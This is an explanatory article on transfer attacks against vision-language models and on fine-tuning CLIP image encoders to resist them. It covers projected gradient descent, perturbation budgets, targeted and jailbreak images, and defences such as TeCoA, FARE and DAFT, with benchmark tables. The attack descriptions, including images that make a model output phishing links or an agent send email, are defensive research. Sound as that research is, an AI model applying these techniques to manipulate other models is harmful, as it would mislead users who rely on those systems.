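# Fine-tuning vision-language models to resist image perturbations transferred from proxy models

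## How an image built on one model can fool another

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and sometimes control other software. As with older image classifiers, an attacker can completely change a VLM's output by altering the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call this alteration an adversarial perturbation.

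An attacker needs a model's weights to calculate a good perturbation, but the owners of many commercial models keep the weights private. Attackers usually get around this by calculating the perturbation on a different model that anyone can download, then sending the altered image to the private model. The downloadable model is called the proxy (many papers write "surrogate"), the private model is the target, and the procedure is a transfer attack.

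Developers can defend a target by changing its weights. In adversarial fine-tuning, they train a finished model further on perturbed images so that its output stays correct, or at least unchanged. In refusal fine-tuning, they train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. A model is "hardened" after either treatment and "undefended" before it. To test whether either treatment works against transfer attacks, researchers have to use images built on another model, and the result depends a good deal on which model they pick.

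### The parts of a VLM

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a convenient example because many of the defence studies use it. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two existing networks. One is an image encoder, which turns a picture into a set of vectors called an embedding, and the other is Vicuna, a language model trained for conversation. A connecting layer, which in the original version is a single matrix *W* of trainable weights, converts the encoder's vectors *Z* into *H* = *WZ*. The vectors in *H* have the same number of dimensions as the ones Vicuna uses for words, so Vicuna can process the picture as if it were extra words next to the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this arrangement as a minimal template for VLMs built around a language model.

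Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder's weights fixed in both. They first trained *W* alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained *W* and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images.

That encoder came from CLIP, a public model whose image encoder and text encoder were trained together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that a picture and a sentence about the same thing get similar vectors. CLIP can classify images without further training. The user encodes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat" for each candidate label and picks the label whose sentence vector is closest to the image's vector. Because CLIP's image vectors already line up with language, they are a natural input for a language model, and many VLM builders have reused CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that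 LLaVA and another open VLM, OpenFlamingo, use the same CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, and both keep it frozen, although their language models and connecting parts differ.

Anyone can download the exact image encoder that LLaVA or OpenFlamingo uses, which is very useful to an attacker. A perturbation that scrambles the embedding in one model will also scramble it in the other. The attack then succeeds if the scrambled embedding changes the text the model generates.

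A shared encoder makes transfer easier but isn't required. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on CLIP and used them to attack VLMs with quite different designs, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The attacks succeeded, though less often than on LLaVA. They also worked on commercial models once the researchers computed each perturbation on several versions of CLIP together and varied the image during the calculation.

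### The perturbation budget

Studies of these attacks set a limit, called the perturbation budget, on how far the attacker may change each pixel value. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers write the budget as a fraction of that range. At a budget of 4/255, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124.

Each change must be small, but the attacker can change every value at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and the attacker can move each one in whichever direction does the most damage. The limit is written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation, ε is the budget, and ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single value.

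Researchers disagree somewhat about how visible such changes are. Schlarmann and colleagues call 2/255 completely imperceptible and say that a user who looks closely could notice 4/255, while other researchers describe even 8/255 as imperceptible. An undefended CLIP fails well below all of these levels. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) list results for a budget of 1/255, which lowers CLIP's accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds from 87.4% to 1.0%.

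Random noise does far less harm than a perturbation of the same size that an attacker chooses using the model's gradient. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the model's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings any value that has changed too much back within the allowed limit, and repeats, often a hundred times.

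### Attackers and their aims

An attacker who has all the target model's weights can run a white-box attack, which calculates backward from the output text through the language model, the connecting layer and the encoder to the pixels. This takes a lot of compute, and the resulting perturbation is closely fitted to that one model.

An encoder-only attack uses just the image encoder, without the language model or any text output. The attacker pushes the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, or towards the embedding of another picture. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes little compute. If the target uses the same public encoder, the attacker in effect has white-box access to the first part of the target.

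The term "transfer attack" describes where the image goes, so it covers perturbations computed on a whole VLM and those computed on an encoder alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack computed on an encoder succeeds only if the perturbation alters the embedding in the target's own encoder and the altered embedding then changes the text that the target's language model produces. Either step can fail, because different encoders weight different regions of the same picture, and the regions that matter most to an encoder on its own often differ from the ones that matter to the finished VLM when it writes a caption.

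Attackers also have different goals. Some want the model to misdescribe the image. In an untargeted attack, any wrong caption or answer will do, while in a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the text in advance. Schlarmann and colleagues describe a third party who posts altered pictures on the web, so that when an honest user asks a VLM about one, it responds with a link to a phishing site or a false claim about vaccines. The alteration has to be invisible because the user is also looking at the picture.

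Other attackers want the model to comply with a harmful request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. An image altered for this purpose is called a jailbreak image. The attacker may be the user, who doesn't need to hide the alteration, so researchers allow much larger perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreak images with perturbations of up to 64/255.

Images built to make one model misdescribe them often fool other models too, while jailbreak images mostly do not transfer. A plausible reason is that misdescription needs only a wrong embedding, and image encoders resemble one another, whereas a jailbreak must also overcome the refusal training of a particular language model. Whatever the reason, good results against transferred misdescription images are weak evidence that a defence stops jailbreaks, and a low jailbreak rate on transferred images may not be due to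 the defence.

### The first transfer tests on large VLMs

The transfer threat to large VLMs goes back to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker wants the target model to output something close to a chosen sentence. It has no access to the model's internals, cannot change the text prompt, and may change each pixel value by at most 8. The researchers paired photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with captions drawn at random from another dataset, so each photograph and its caption were unrelated.

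They used CLIP and BLIP, an early captioning model, as proxies and tried two methods. The first pulled the picture's embedding towards the embedding of the chosen sentence. The second had an image generator draw the sentence, then pulled the picture's embedding towards the drawing's embedding. They gave the altered pictures to six VLMs.

The second recipe transferred better, but its effect varied greatly between targets. It moved the outputs of BLIP and UniDiffuser, a model that generates both images and text, a long way towards the chosen sentence. It had a moderate effect on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and almost none on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. The first recipe looked much stronger on the proxies but transferred worse, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the proxies.

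In a further test, the attacker could also send the target many slightly different versions of the image and read the replies. This raised the scores on all six models, including LLaVA. In one example, the attacker aimed for "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and BLIP-2 captioned a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

Zhao and colleagues claim a high success rate, but their main results are average similarity scores between the model's output and the attacker's chosen sentence. Unperturbed images already get middling scores, so we can't tell from the averages how often an attack worked. They also tested only targeted attacks. A caption can be quite wrong without being any closer to the attacker's sentence, so LLaVA's apparent resistance does not mean that its descriptions of transferred images stayed accurate. Their lasting contribution is the set-up,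 with a public encoder as proxy and a full VLM as target, which later tests of defences adopted.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. They worked on image classifiers and wrote the goal as a contest between an attacker who picks the perturbation and a defender who picks the weights:

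$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* the right answer, θ the model's weights and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses. In practice, for each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current model and then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

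*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) keeps the same structure for a VLM and uses a loss that increases as the correct output text becomes less probable, given the image and the prompt. Developers who train only the encoder can use a loss on its embeddings instead. In refusal fine-tuning, the correct text is a refusal, and developers may include the inner attack or leave it out.

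The inner attacker in the formula has white-box access to the target and uses no proxy. The maximum covers every perturbation within the budget, including any computed on CLIP or another proxy. If training pushed the worst loss close to zero on every image, transfer attacks within that budget would fail along with all others.

Training never fully achieves the formula's guarantee. PGD finds a bad perturbation without proving that it is the worst, and the remaining loss is usually considerable. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. Transfer was the easier test, as expected, and a good result on it is not evidence that a model is safe once its weights leak. The formula also gives no guarantee beyond the budget ε, which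 matters for jailbreak images with perturbations of 16/255 or more.

### Measuring attack and defence

Most of the studies score captions with CIDEr, a metric introduced in *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) to measure how closely a caption agrees with what people write about the same picture. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out the formula, which compares sequences of one to four words in the model's caption with those in each human caption, gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, and averages the similarity over the human captions. Researchers then scale the result, so a good model can exceed 100. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, undefended LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 3.1 under a white-box attack at 4/255.

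For questions about images the measure is accuracy, the percentage of answers that agree with those people gave.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the desired output, so lower is better for the defender. Studies define success differently. Zhang and colleagues count answers that were right on the original image but wrong on the perturbed one, and they use another VLM to judge captions. In their targeted tests, Schlarmann and colleagues count only outputs that contain the attacker's exact text. Interpreting a jailbreak success rate also requires knowing how often the model gives harmful output without an attack. Undefended LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful output on 12 of 40 harmful prompts when the image was unperturbed, so a rate of 30% on jailbreak images would mean that the perturbation had not raised the rate.

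A defence needs at least a clean score, measured on unperturbed images, and a transferred score, measured on images perturbed on a proxy. The clean score matters because an encoder that produced the same vector for every image would be immune to all perturbations but useless. Real defences can also lose clean performance, though less severely. Fu and Zhang report results for a dataset of car models, again at 1/255 and with the attack run on the model under test. Undefended CLIP scored 52.0% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, while one hardened version scored 20.9% and 8.8%.

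The undefended target's clean and transferred scores are also needed. If the two are close, the attack did not transfer, and a hardened model's equally good performance on the same images is not evidence that it resists the attack.

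## Fine-tuning the image encoder on perturbed images

Many VLMs reuse CLIP's image encoder and keep it frozen, so making that encoder harder to fool can protect all of them at once. The main methods change only the encoder's weights. They all use the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with PGD as the inner attack. They differ mostly in how they measure the damage that a perturbation does, which matters a lot once the encoder goes back into a VLM.

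### TeCoA: matching the right class text

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, dates from 2022 and is the usual baseline for later work. It treats CLIP as a classifier and measures damage as classification error. Write φ(*x*) for the encoder's vector for image *x*, and ψ(*t<sub>k</sub>*) for the text encoder's vector for "A photo of" followed by the name of class *k*. The score of class *k* is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, *f<sub>k</sub>* = cos(φ(*x*), ψ(*t<sub>k</sub>*)), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Schlarmann and colleagues write the loss for an image of class *y* as

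$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\left(\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the right class out of *K* classes. The loss falls as the image's vector gets closer to the right text's vector and further from those of the wrong texts.

A training step starts with a labelled photograph from ImageNet. PGD alters its pixels, within the budget, to raise the loss. The developer then updates the image encoder to lower the loss on the altered photograph, so that the embedding of a perturbed picture of a cat is still close to the embedding of the text "cat". The text encoder does not change.

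TeCoA's developers used a fairly light attack during training. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), they ran two PGD steps per image at a budget of 1/255, over ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained a small version of CLIP with a different optimiser and ten PGD steps over two epochs, which takes about the same compute. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet images at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. On 13 other datasets, average accuracy on clean images rose from 50.3% to 53.1%, but accuracy under the same attack stayed at 38.2%, so the new settings improved robustness only on the dataset used for training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopts the new settings, while *AGFT* (2026), which presents a later method, follows the original ones. "TeCoA" scores in different papers may therefore come from rather different encoders.

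Schlarmann and colleagues find two faults in the loss. One is that training uses a fixed set of texts, the ImageNet class names. The loss does not preserve an image's position relative to any other text, so the encoder can badly distort the vectors for things outside those classes. They see no easy remedy.

The other fault is that training can change the length of the encoder's vectors, by a different factor for each image, without affecting the loss, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same cosine similarity with every text vector. This does not harm CLIP as a classifier, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors without normalizing their length. A vector ten times too long gives the language model an input ten times too large, unlike any it was trained on. Retraining the layer that connects the encoder to the language model could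 fix this, but every VLM that uses the encoder would need this extra training.

### FARE: keeping the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues designed their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), to avoid both faults. It uses no labels and no text. It measures damage as the distance between the vector that the new encoder gives the perturbed image and the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one:

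$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\varphi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\varphi(z) - \varphi_{\text{Org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here φ<sub>Org</sub> is the original encoder, φ is the encoder being fine-tuned, and *z* is any image within the budget ε of the clean image *x*. The double bars with a subscript 2 denote Euclidean distance.

The developer runs each clean image through a frozen copy of the original encoder and keeps the resulting vector as the reference. PGD then perturbs the image in ten steps, each changing pixel values by up to 1/255, to move the new encoder's vector as far from the reference as possible. Finally, the developer updates the new encoder to move its vector for the perturbed image back toward the reference.

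This single loss also preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary images. The budget allows a perturbation of zero, so the maximum is at least the distance for the clean image. If training drove the loss to zero, the new encoder would give every clean training image its old vector. Because the loss compares whole vectors, it also penalises changes in length.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet and put the compute at about 0.2% of that used for CLIP's original training. CLIP's training made 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion image presentations. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images, and FARE processes each one about eleven times per epoch, ten times for the attack and once for the update. By this rough count, two epochs take about 28 million presentations, which is also about 0.2% of CLIP's total.

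The researchers trained one version at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255. In tests on the smaller CLIP, adding up the absolute differences between the vectors instead of the squared differences gave nearly the same results. The learning rate mattered more. A rate ten times higher raised accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from other datasets, and they chose the lower rate.

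### How much the bound on drift guarantees

CLIP classifies by comparing cosines, while FARE controls distances. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For any image *x* and any text *t*,

$$\left|\cos(\varphi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\varphi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\varphi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\varphi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\left\|\varphi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\varphi_{\text{Org}}(x)\right\|_2$$

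where φ<sub>FT</sub> is the encoder after fine-tuning. The left side is the change in similarity between the image and the text. The last factor on the right is the drift, meaning how far the image's vector has moved.

The proof starts from the fact that a cosine depends on the text vector only through its direction, so the change in cosine cannot exceed the distance between the two image vectors after both are scaled to length 1. Two things contribute to that distance, the drift itself and the difference between the vectors' original lengths. The difference in length is never larger than the drift, which gives the factor of 2.

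Suppose both vectors have a length of at least 10 and the drift is 0.5. The minimum is then at most 2/10, so the similarity changes by at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the correct label's similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other label's, it would still be the highest even if it fell by 0.1 and another label's rose by 0.1. The bound holds for every text, including those not used in training, which answers the first objection to TeCoA.

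Actual drift is much larger than in this example. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the following average squared distances on 500 ImageNet images that they had not used for training.

| Encoder | Clean image | Image attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
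| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

A squared distance of 47.6 corresponds to a drift of about 6.9. With vectors of length 10, the bound would allow the similarity to change by 1.38. Two cosines can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is weak. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, the vectors would have to be at least 138 long. The theorem shows that less drift is better, but tests are needed to show that the trained encoder preserves CLIP's behaviour.

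The measurements support what Schlarmann and colleagues say about TeCoA. Its vectors are far from the originals even without an attack, and an attack moves them only a little further away. TeCoA has made the encoder stable, but around positions that are wrong for a language model trained on the original vectors.

### Putting the new encoder into a VLM

If the new encoder produces vectors *Z* + Δ where the old one produced *Z*, LLaVA's connecting matrix *W* turns them into *WZ* + *W*Δ. When Δ is small, the language model's input is nearly the same as before. The new encoder also takes images of the same size and returns vectors of the same shape, so a developer can replace the encoder's weights without changing the connecting layer or the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

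CLIP's encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each one, plus a summary vector for the whole picture. FARE's loss and the theorem directly cover only the summary vector, which leaves a gap because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the patch vectors, and LLaVA takes them from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the patch vectors in the loss, but left them out because this took more memory and compute without improving results. Training the summary vector apparently stabilizes the patch vectors too, since they share nearly all the layers.

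The swap works only for VLMs that use the original encoder unchanged. Developers of some newer VLMs train the encoder with the rest of the model, so its vectors differ from those of public CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to such an encoder after the VLM is trained, with the VLM's own encoder as the reference, but they did not test this.

### PMG-AFT: matching the original model's predictions

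Another way to limit the damage that TeCoA does is to keep its loss and add terms that hold the encoder near the original. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, call their version PMG-AFT. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \alpha L_{\text{general}} + \beta L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term is TeCoA's classification loss on the perturbed image. The second compares the class probabilities that the new and original encoders produce for the perturbed image. The third compares the new encoder's probabilities for the perturbed and clean versions of the image. Both comparisons use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers got the best results with α and β both set to 1.

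The second term is a little odd because it uses the original encoder's output on a perturbed image as a guide, even though that encoder is easy to fool. But PGD computes the perturbation on the new encoder, so the original's output is wrong only to the extent that the perturbation transfers to it. At the start of training the two encoders are identical, so the perturbation fools both. The guide presumably becomes more reliable as the encoders diverge.

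Wang and colleagues trained a small CLIP on TinyImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes, and tested it on 16 datasets with perturbations of up to 1/255. Average accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 17.4% for undefended CLIP, 27.0% for TeCoA and 32.0% for PMG-AFT. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, the averages fell to 1.7%, 10.3% and 17.9%. The order stayed the same, but the weaker attack had made every model look much safer than it was.

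Adding the second term to TeCoA raised average accuracy under PGD by only 1.5 points and mainly helped on clean images. Adding the third raised accuracy under PGD by another 3.6 points. Most of the gain in robustness therefore came from the third term, which trains the new encoder to produce similar outputs for clean and perturbed images.

When PMG-AFT was changed to match features (the vectors themselves) instead of class probabilities, accuracy under attack dropped from 32.0% to 22.9%. This doesn't necessarily count against FARE, which also matches features but uses a different reference. PMG-AFT's reference is the original encoder's output for the perturbed image, while FARE uses its output for the clean image, where the original encoder is reliable.

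### Sim-CLIP: matching direction only

Like FARE, *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) compares vectors without labels, but it uses cosine similarity instead of distance. It runs the clean and perturbed images through the same encoder to get vectors *R<sub>c</sub>* and *R<sub>p</sub>*, and trains the encoder to make them point in the same direction.

This objective has a trivial solution, the useless encoder that gives every image the same vector. To prevent this, Sim-CLIP uses a technique called stop-gradient. The training step first holds *R<sub>c</sub>* constant and moves *R<sub>p</sub>* towards it, then holds *R<sub>p</sub>* constant and moves *R<sub>c</sub>*, and averages the two:

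$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R_p, \text{stopgrad}(R_c)\big) + \cos\big(R_c, \text{stopgrad}(R_p)\big)\Big]$$

Earlier methods of this kind avoided the trivial solution by using very large batches of images or a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, both of which need more memory.

Hossain and Imteaj make two arguments against FARE's squared distance. The first is that distances between points tend to become nearly equal in spaces with many dimensions, so a perturbed image may be about as far from its clean version as from an unrelated picture. This is a real concern in general, but in the measurements above, FARE reduces the distance under attack from about 30 to about 9, so the distance does carry useful information here. The second is that squared distance favours similarity between pixels over similarity of meaning. This seems mistaken, since FARE compares embeddings, not pixels.

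Their account of FARE also omits its frozen reference. They write FARE's loss as a comparison between two outputs of the same encoder, as in Sim-CLIP, but FARE compares the new encoder's output with the original's. The difference matters when the new encoder is swapped into a VLM, because nothing in Sim-CLIP's loss ties the new vectors to the old ones, and cosine similarity doesn't constrain their length. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same weakness in TeCoA. Sim-CLIP still works in practice, perhaps because brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate doesn't change the encoder much.

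### DAFT: adding captions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the group behind PMG-AFT, published *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* in July 2026. Their method, DAFT, combines FARE's distance with a new loss based on full captions. They reason that class names give too little information for a model that has to describe scenes and answer questions, and that FARE, which uses no text, does not train against attacks that break the match between picture and text.

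For the caption loss, the text encoder turns a batch of 64 captions into vectors. One caption describes the training image. From the other 63, the method picks the one whose vector is most similar to that of the perturbed image, which is the wrong caption that the model is most likely to confuse with the right one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\big(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}} + a,\ 0\big)$$

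where each *s* is the cosine similarity between the perturbed image and a caption, and the margin *a* is 0.2. If the right caption scores 0.30 and the wrong one 0.25, the loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2. The full DAFT loss adds half of FARE's squared distance to this. PGD uses the same combined loss to find the perturbation, so training covers attacks on the caption match as well as on the embedding.

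The choice of wrong caption is critical. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar caption instead, accuracy on attacked images fell to 0.2%, about the same as with no defence. The image's similarity to the right caption already exceeds its similarity to this wrong one by the full margin, so the loss is zero almost from the start and the encoder learns nothing.

They also trained encoders with each part of the loss alone and tested them under white-box attack at 2/255. The scores are averages over 11 classification datasets, two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about images.

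| Training signal | Classification (%) | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels and embedding distance | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Captions only | 33.7 | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| Embedding distance only | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Captions and embedding distance (DAFT) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |

Using embedding distance alone is equivalent to FARE and accounts for most of DAFT's robustness. Adding captions gains 2.3 CIDEr points and about one percentage point on the other tasks. Using captions alone does worse than FARE everywhere.

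The first row is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues present it as DAFT with class labels in place of captions, and conclude from the large gap that captions are the better signal. But the three scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for PMG-AFT, which has a different loss. If the row is PMG-AFT, the comparison varies the loss as well as the kind of text, and the advantage of captions over labels may be smaller than it looks.

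### Other variants

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups these methods by what they preserve. FARE matches features, PMG-AFT matches predictions, and AdvFLYP matches both while training on image-text pairs from the web. The paper's own method limits how far each image's vector may drift from the original, based on how CLIP's original text encoder responds around that image.

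Other methods intervene inside the encoder. According to *AGFT*, TGA-ZSR adds modules that refine and constrain the encoder's attention (how it weights different parts of a picture), and GLADIATOR spreads information over more dimensions of the embedding and adds noise to it. AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) has the same aim as TeCoA and PMG-AFT, robust classification on datasets outside the training set. For its comparison, *AGFT* retuned PMG-AFT's learning rate because the original settings came from a smaller dataset and might not suit ImageNet.

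### Results under white-box attack

White-box scores give a lower reference point for transfer tests, because a perfect white-box attack would do at least as much harm as any transferred image within the same perturbation budget. Real attacks are not perfect, though, and the measured harm depends heavily on how thorough they are.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the whole VLM. COCO has five human captions per image, and they ran 100 steps against each one with an improved form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. After each run they dropped the images whose captions were already bad, which saved compute for a more precise attack on the rest. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's score rose from 3.1 CIDEr points to 35.3 with TeCoA and 40.9 with FARE, both trained at 4/255. The FARE score is still only 40% of what the same model scores on clean images.

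FARE did not outperform TeCoA on every task. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, LLaVA answered 31.7% correctly at 4/255 with TeCoA, 30.5% with FARE, and 0% with no defense. As image classifiers, the two encoders scored nearly the same on datasets outside the training set, at 31.9% and 32.4%. TeCoA did much better on ImageNet, where its training on labels gave it an advantage.

Hossain and Imteaj ran similar tests with their own attacks, and so did DAFT. All the hardened encoders below were trained at 4/255, and the scores are CIDEr points for LLaVA on COCO images attacked at 4/255.

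| Study | Undefended | TeCoA | FARE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 | – |
| Hossain and Imteaj | 13.5 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 90.3 (Sim-CLIP) |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.1 | 32.9 | 45.2 | 48.1 (DAFT) |

The scores in the second row are about twice as high as the others, probably because the attack was weaker. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their attack with an older, single-stage one on OpenFlamingo with FARE. The older attack left the model with 67.9 points at 2/255 and 55.6 at 4/255, while theirs reduced it to 30.4 and 21.7. For the same model and budgets, Hossain and Imteaj report 67.9 and 56.1, almost exactly what the older attack gives. Sim-CLIP may still protect better than FARE, but its 90.3 and FARE's 40.9 probably come from attacks of different strengths, so they don't show that it protects twice as well.

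DAFT's row needs a different caveat because COCO is a favourable test for DAFT. Its developers trained all the encoders on COCO images instead of ImageNet, and DAFT also learned from COCO captions. On Flickr30k, a captioning dataset that none of the encoders had trained on, DAFT led FARE by 1.2 points at 4/255, compared with 2.9 on COCO.

Hardened encoders do much better when the attacker wants an exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, including advice to sell one's stocks and a command that would make an AI agent send an email. For each sentence, they perturbed 25 images to try to make LLaVA output it, allowing 10,000 steps per image. The attack always succeeded on the undefended model, at both 2/255 and 4/255, and never succeeded when the encoder was trained with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255. Encoders trained at 2/255 also resisted every attack at 2/255, but attacks at 4/255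 succeeded in 3.3% of cases with TeCoA and 2.0% with FARE.

Zero successes in 150 attempts is strong evidence that the attack rarely works, though the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. A failed attack can still leave the user with a wrong caption. In one case, the attacker failed to plant a false claim about vaccines, but LLaVA with FARE described people standing around a pile of boxes, whereas the undefended model had captioned the clean picture as people in a boat on a river.

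### Why this should also block transferred images

These methods should resist transferred perturbations because, as in adversarial training generally, the inner search covers every perturbation within the budget. If FARE's loss on an image is *L*, no perturbed version within the budget can have a vector further than √*L* from the original. In the measurements above, the strongest attack found moved the vector by about 30 in undefended CLIP and by about 9 with FARE. A perturbed image computed on another network, without knowledge of the new weights, should usually move it less.

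The argument depends on the perturbation budget, but protection fades gradually beyond it. In the DAFT tests, LLaVA with FARE trained at 4/255 scored 45.2 on COCO at 4/255 and 28.3 at 8/255, where the undefended model scored 2.1. Encoders trained at a very small budget keep less protection beyond it. The small CLIP that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with FARE at 1/255 classified 38.0% of images correctly at 1/255, 20.1% at 2/255 and 2.9% at 4/255.

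Robustness also depends on the images. Fine-tuning directly lowers the loss only on training images, and the improvement may not carry over to others. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of ordinary photographs, and an encoder that is robust on those may be less robust on satellite pictures or scanned text. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE trained at 4/255 classified 11.1% correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 64.1% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. Part of this gap comes from the encoder's poor accuracy on clean satellite images.

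A further assumption is that the two networks use different features of an image. Some features, such as faint textures, are easy to change with small pixel adjustments, while others, such as the outline of a large object, are not. In the PMG-AFT paper, Wang and colleagues describe adversarial fine-tuning as favouring features that perturbations do not alter. If so, a perturbation built on undefended CLIP will mostly change features that the hardened target has stopped using, so it should fail even where the worst-case loss remains high.

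The white-box scores show that hardened encoders still use some features that an attacker can change with a perturbation of at most 4/255. To find those features, the attacker needs either the target's weights or a proxy that uses the same features, and another hardened encoder is the obvious choice of proxy. Schlarmann and colleagues found that transferred images no longer fooled the hardened models, but they built those images only on undefended models.

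## Transfer tests with an undefended proxy

The attacker in these tests downloads an ordinary VLM, uses it to perturb images, and sends them to a target whose developer has replaced the image encoder with a hardened one. The attacker either doesn't know about the replacement or has no hardened model to use. If fine-tuning the encoder helps against any transfer attack, it should stop this one.

### Swapping images between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA

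Schlarmann and colleagues reused two sets of perturbed COCO images from their white-box attacks at 4/255, one made against undefended OpenFlamingo and the other against undefended LLaVA. They tested both VLMs on both sets, with the original CLIP encoder and with each of four hardened encoders. The table gives the CIDEr scores, with clean scores in the last two rows. The fraction after each method's name is the perturbation size used in training.

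| Source of the images | Target | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 25.5 | 102.5 | 115.9 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 3.1 | 105.7 | 115.5 | 95.7 | 105.3 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 79.0 | 85.5 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| Clean images | LLaVA | 115.5 | 98.4 | 109.9 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
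| Clean images | OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 74.1 |

Undefended LLaVA's score drops from 115.5 to 25.5 on images perturbed using OpenFlamingo as the proxy, and undefended OpenFlamingo's drops from 79.7 to 8.3 on images perturbed using LLaVA. With hardened encoders, LLaVA scores between 93.5 and 115.9 on transferred images and OpenFlamingo between 65.0 and 78.0, all close to their scores on clean images.

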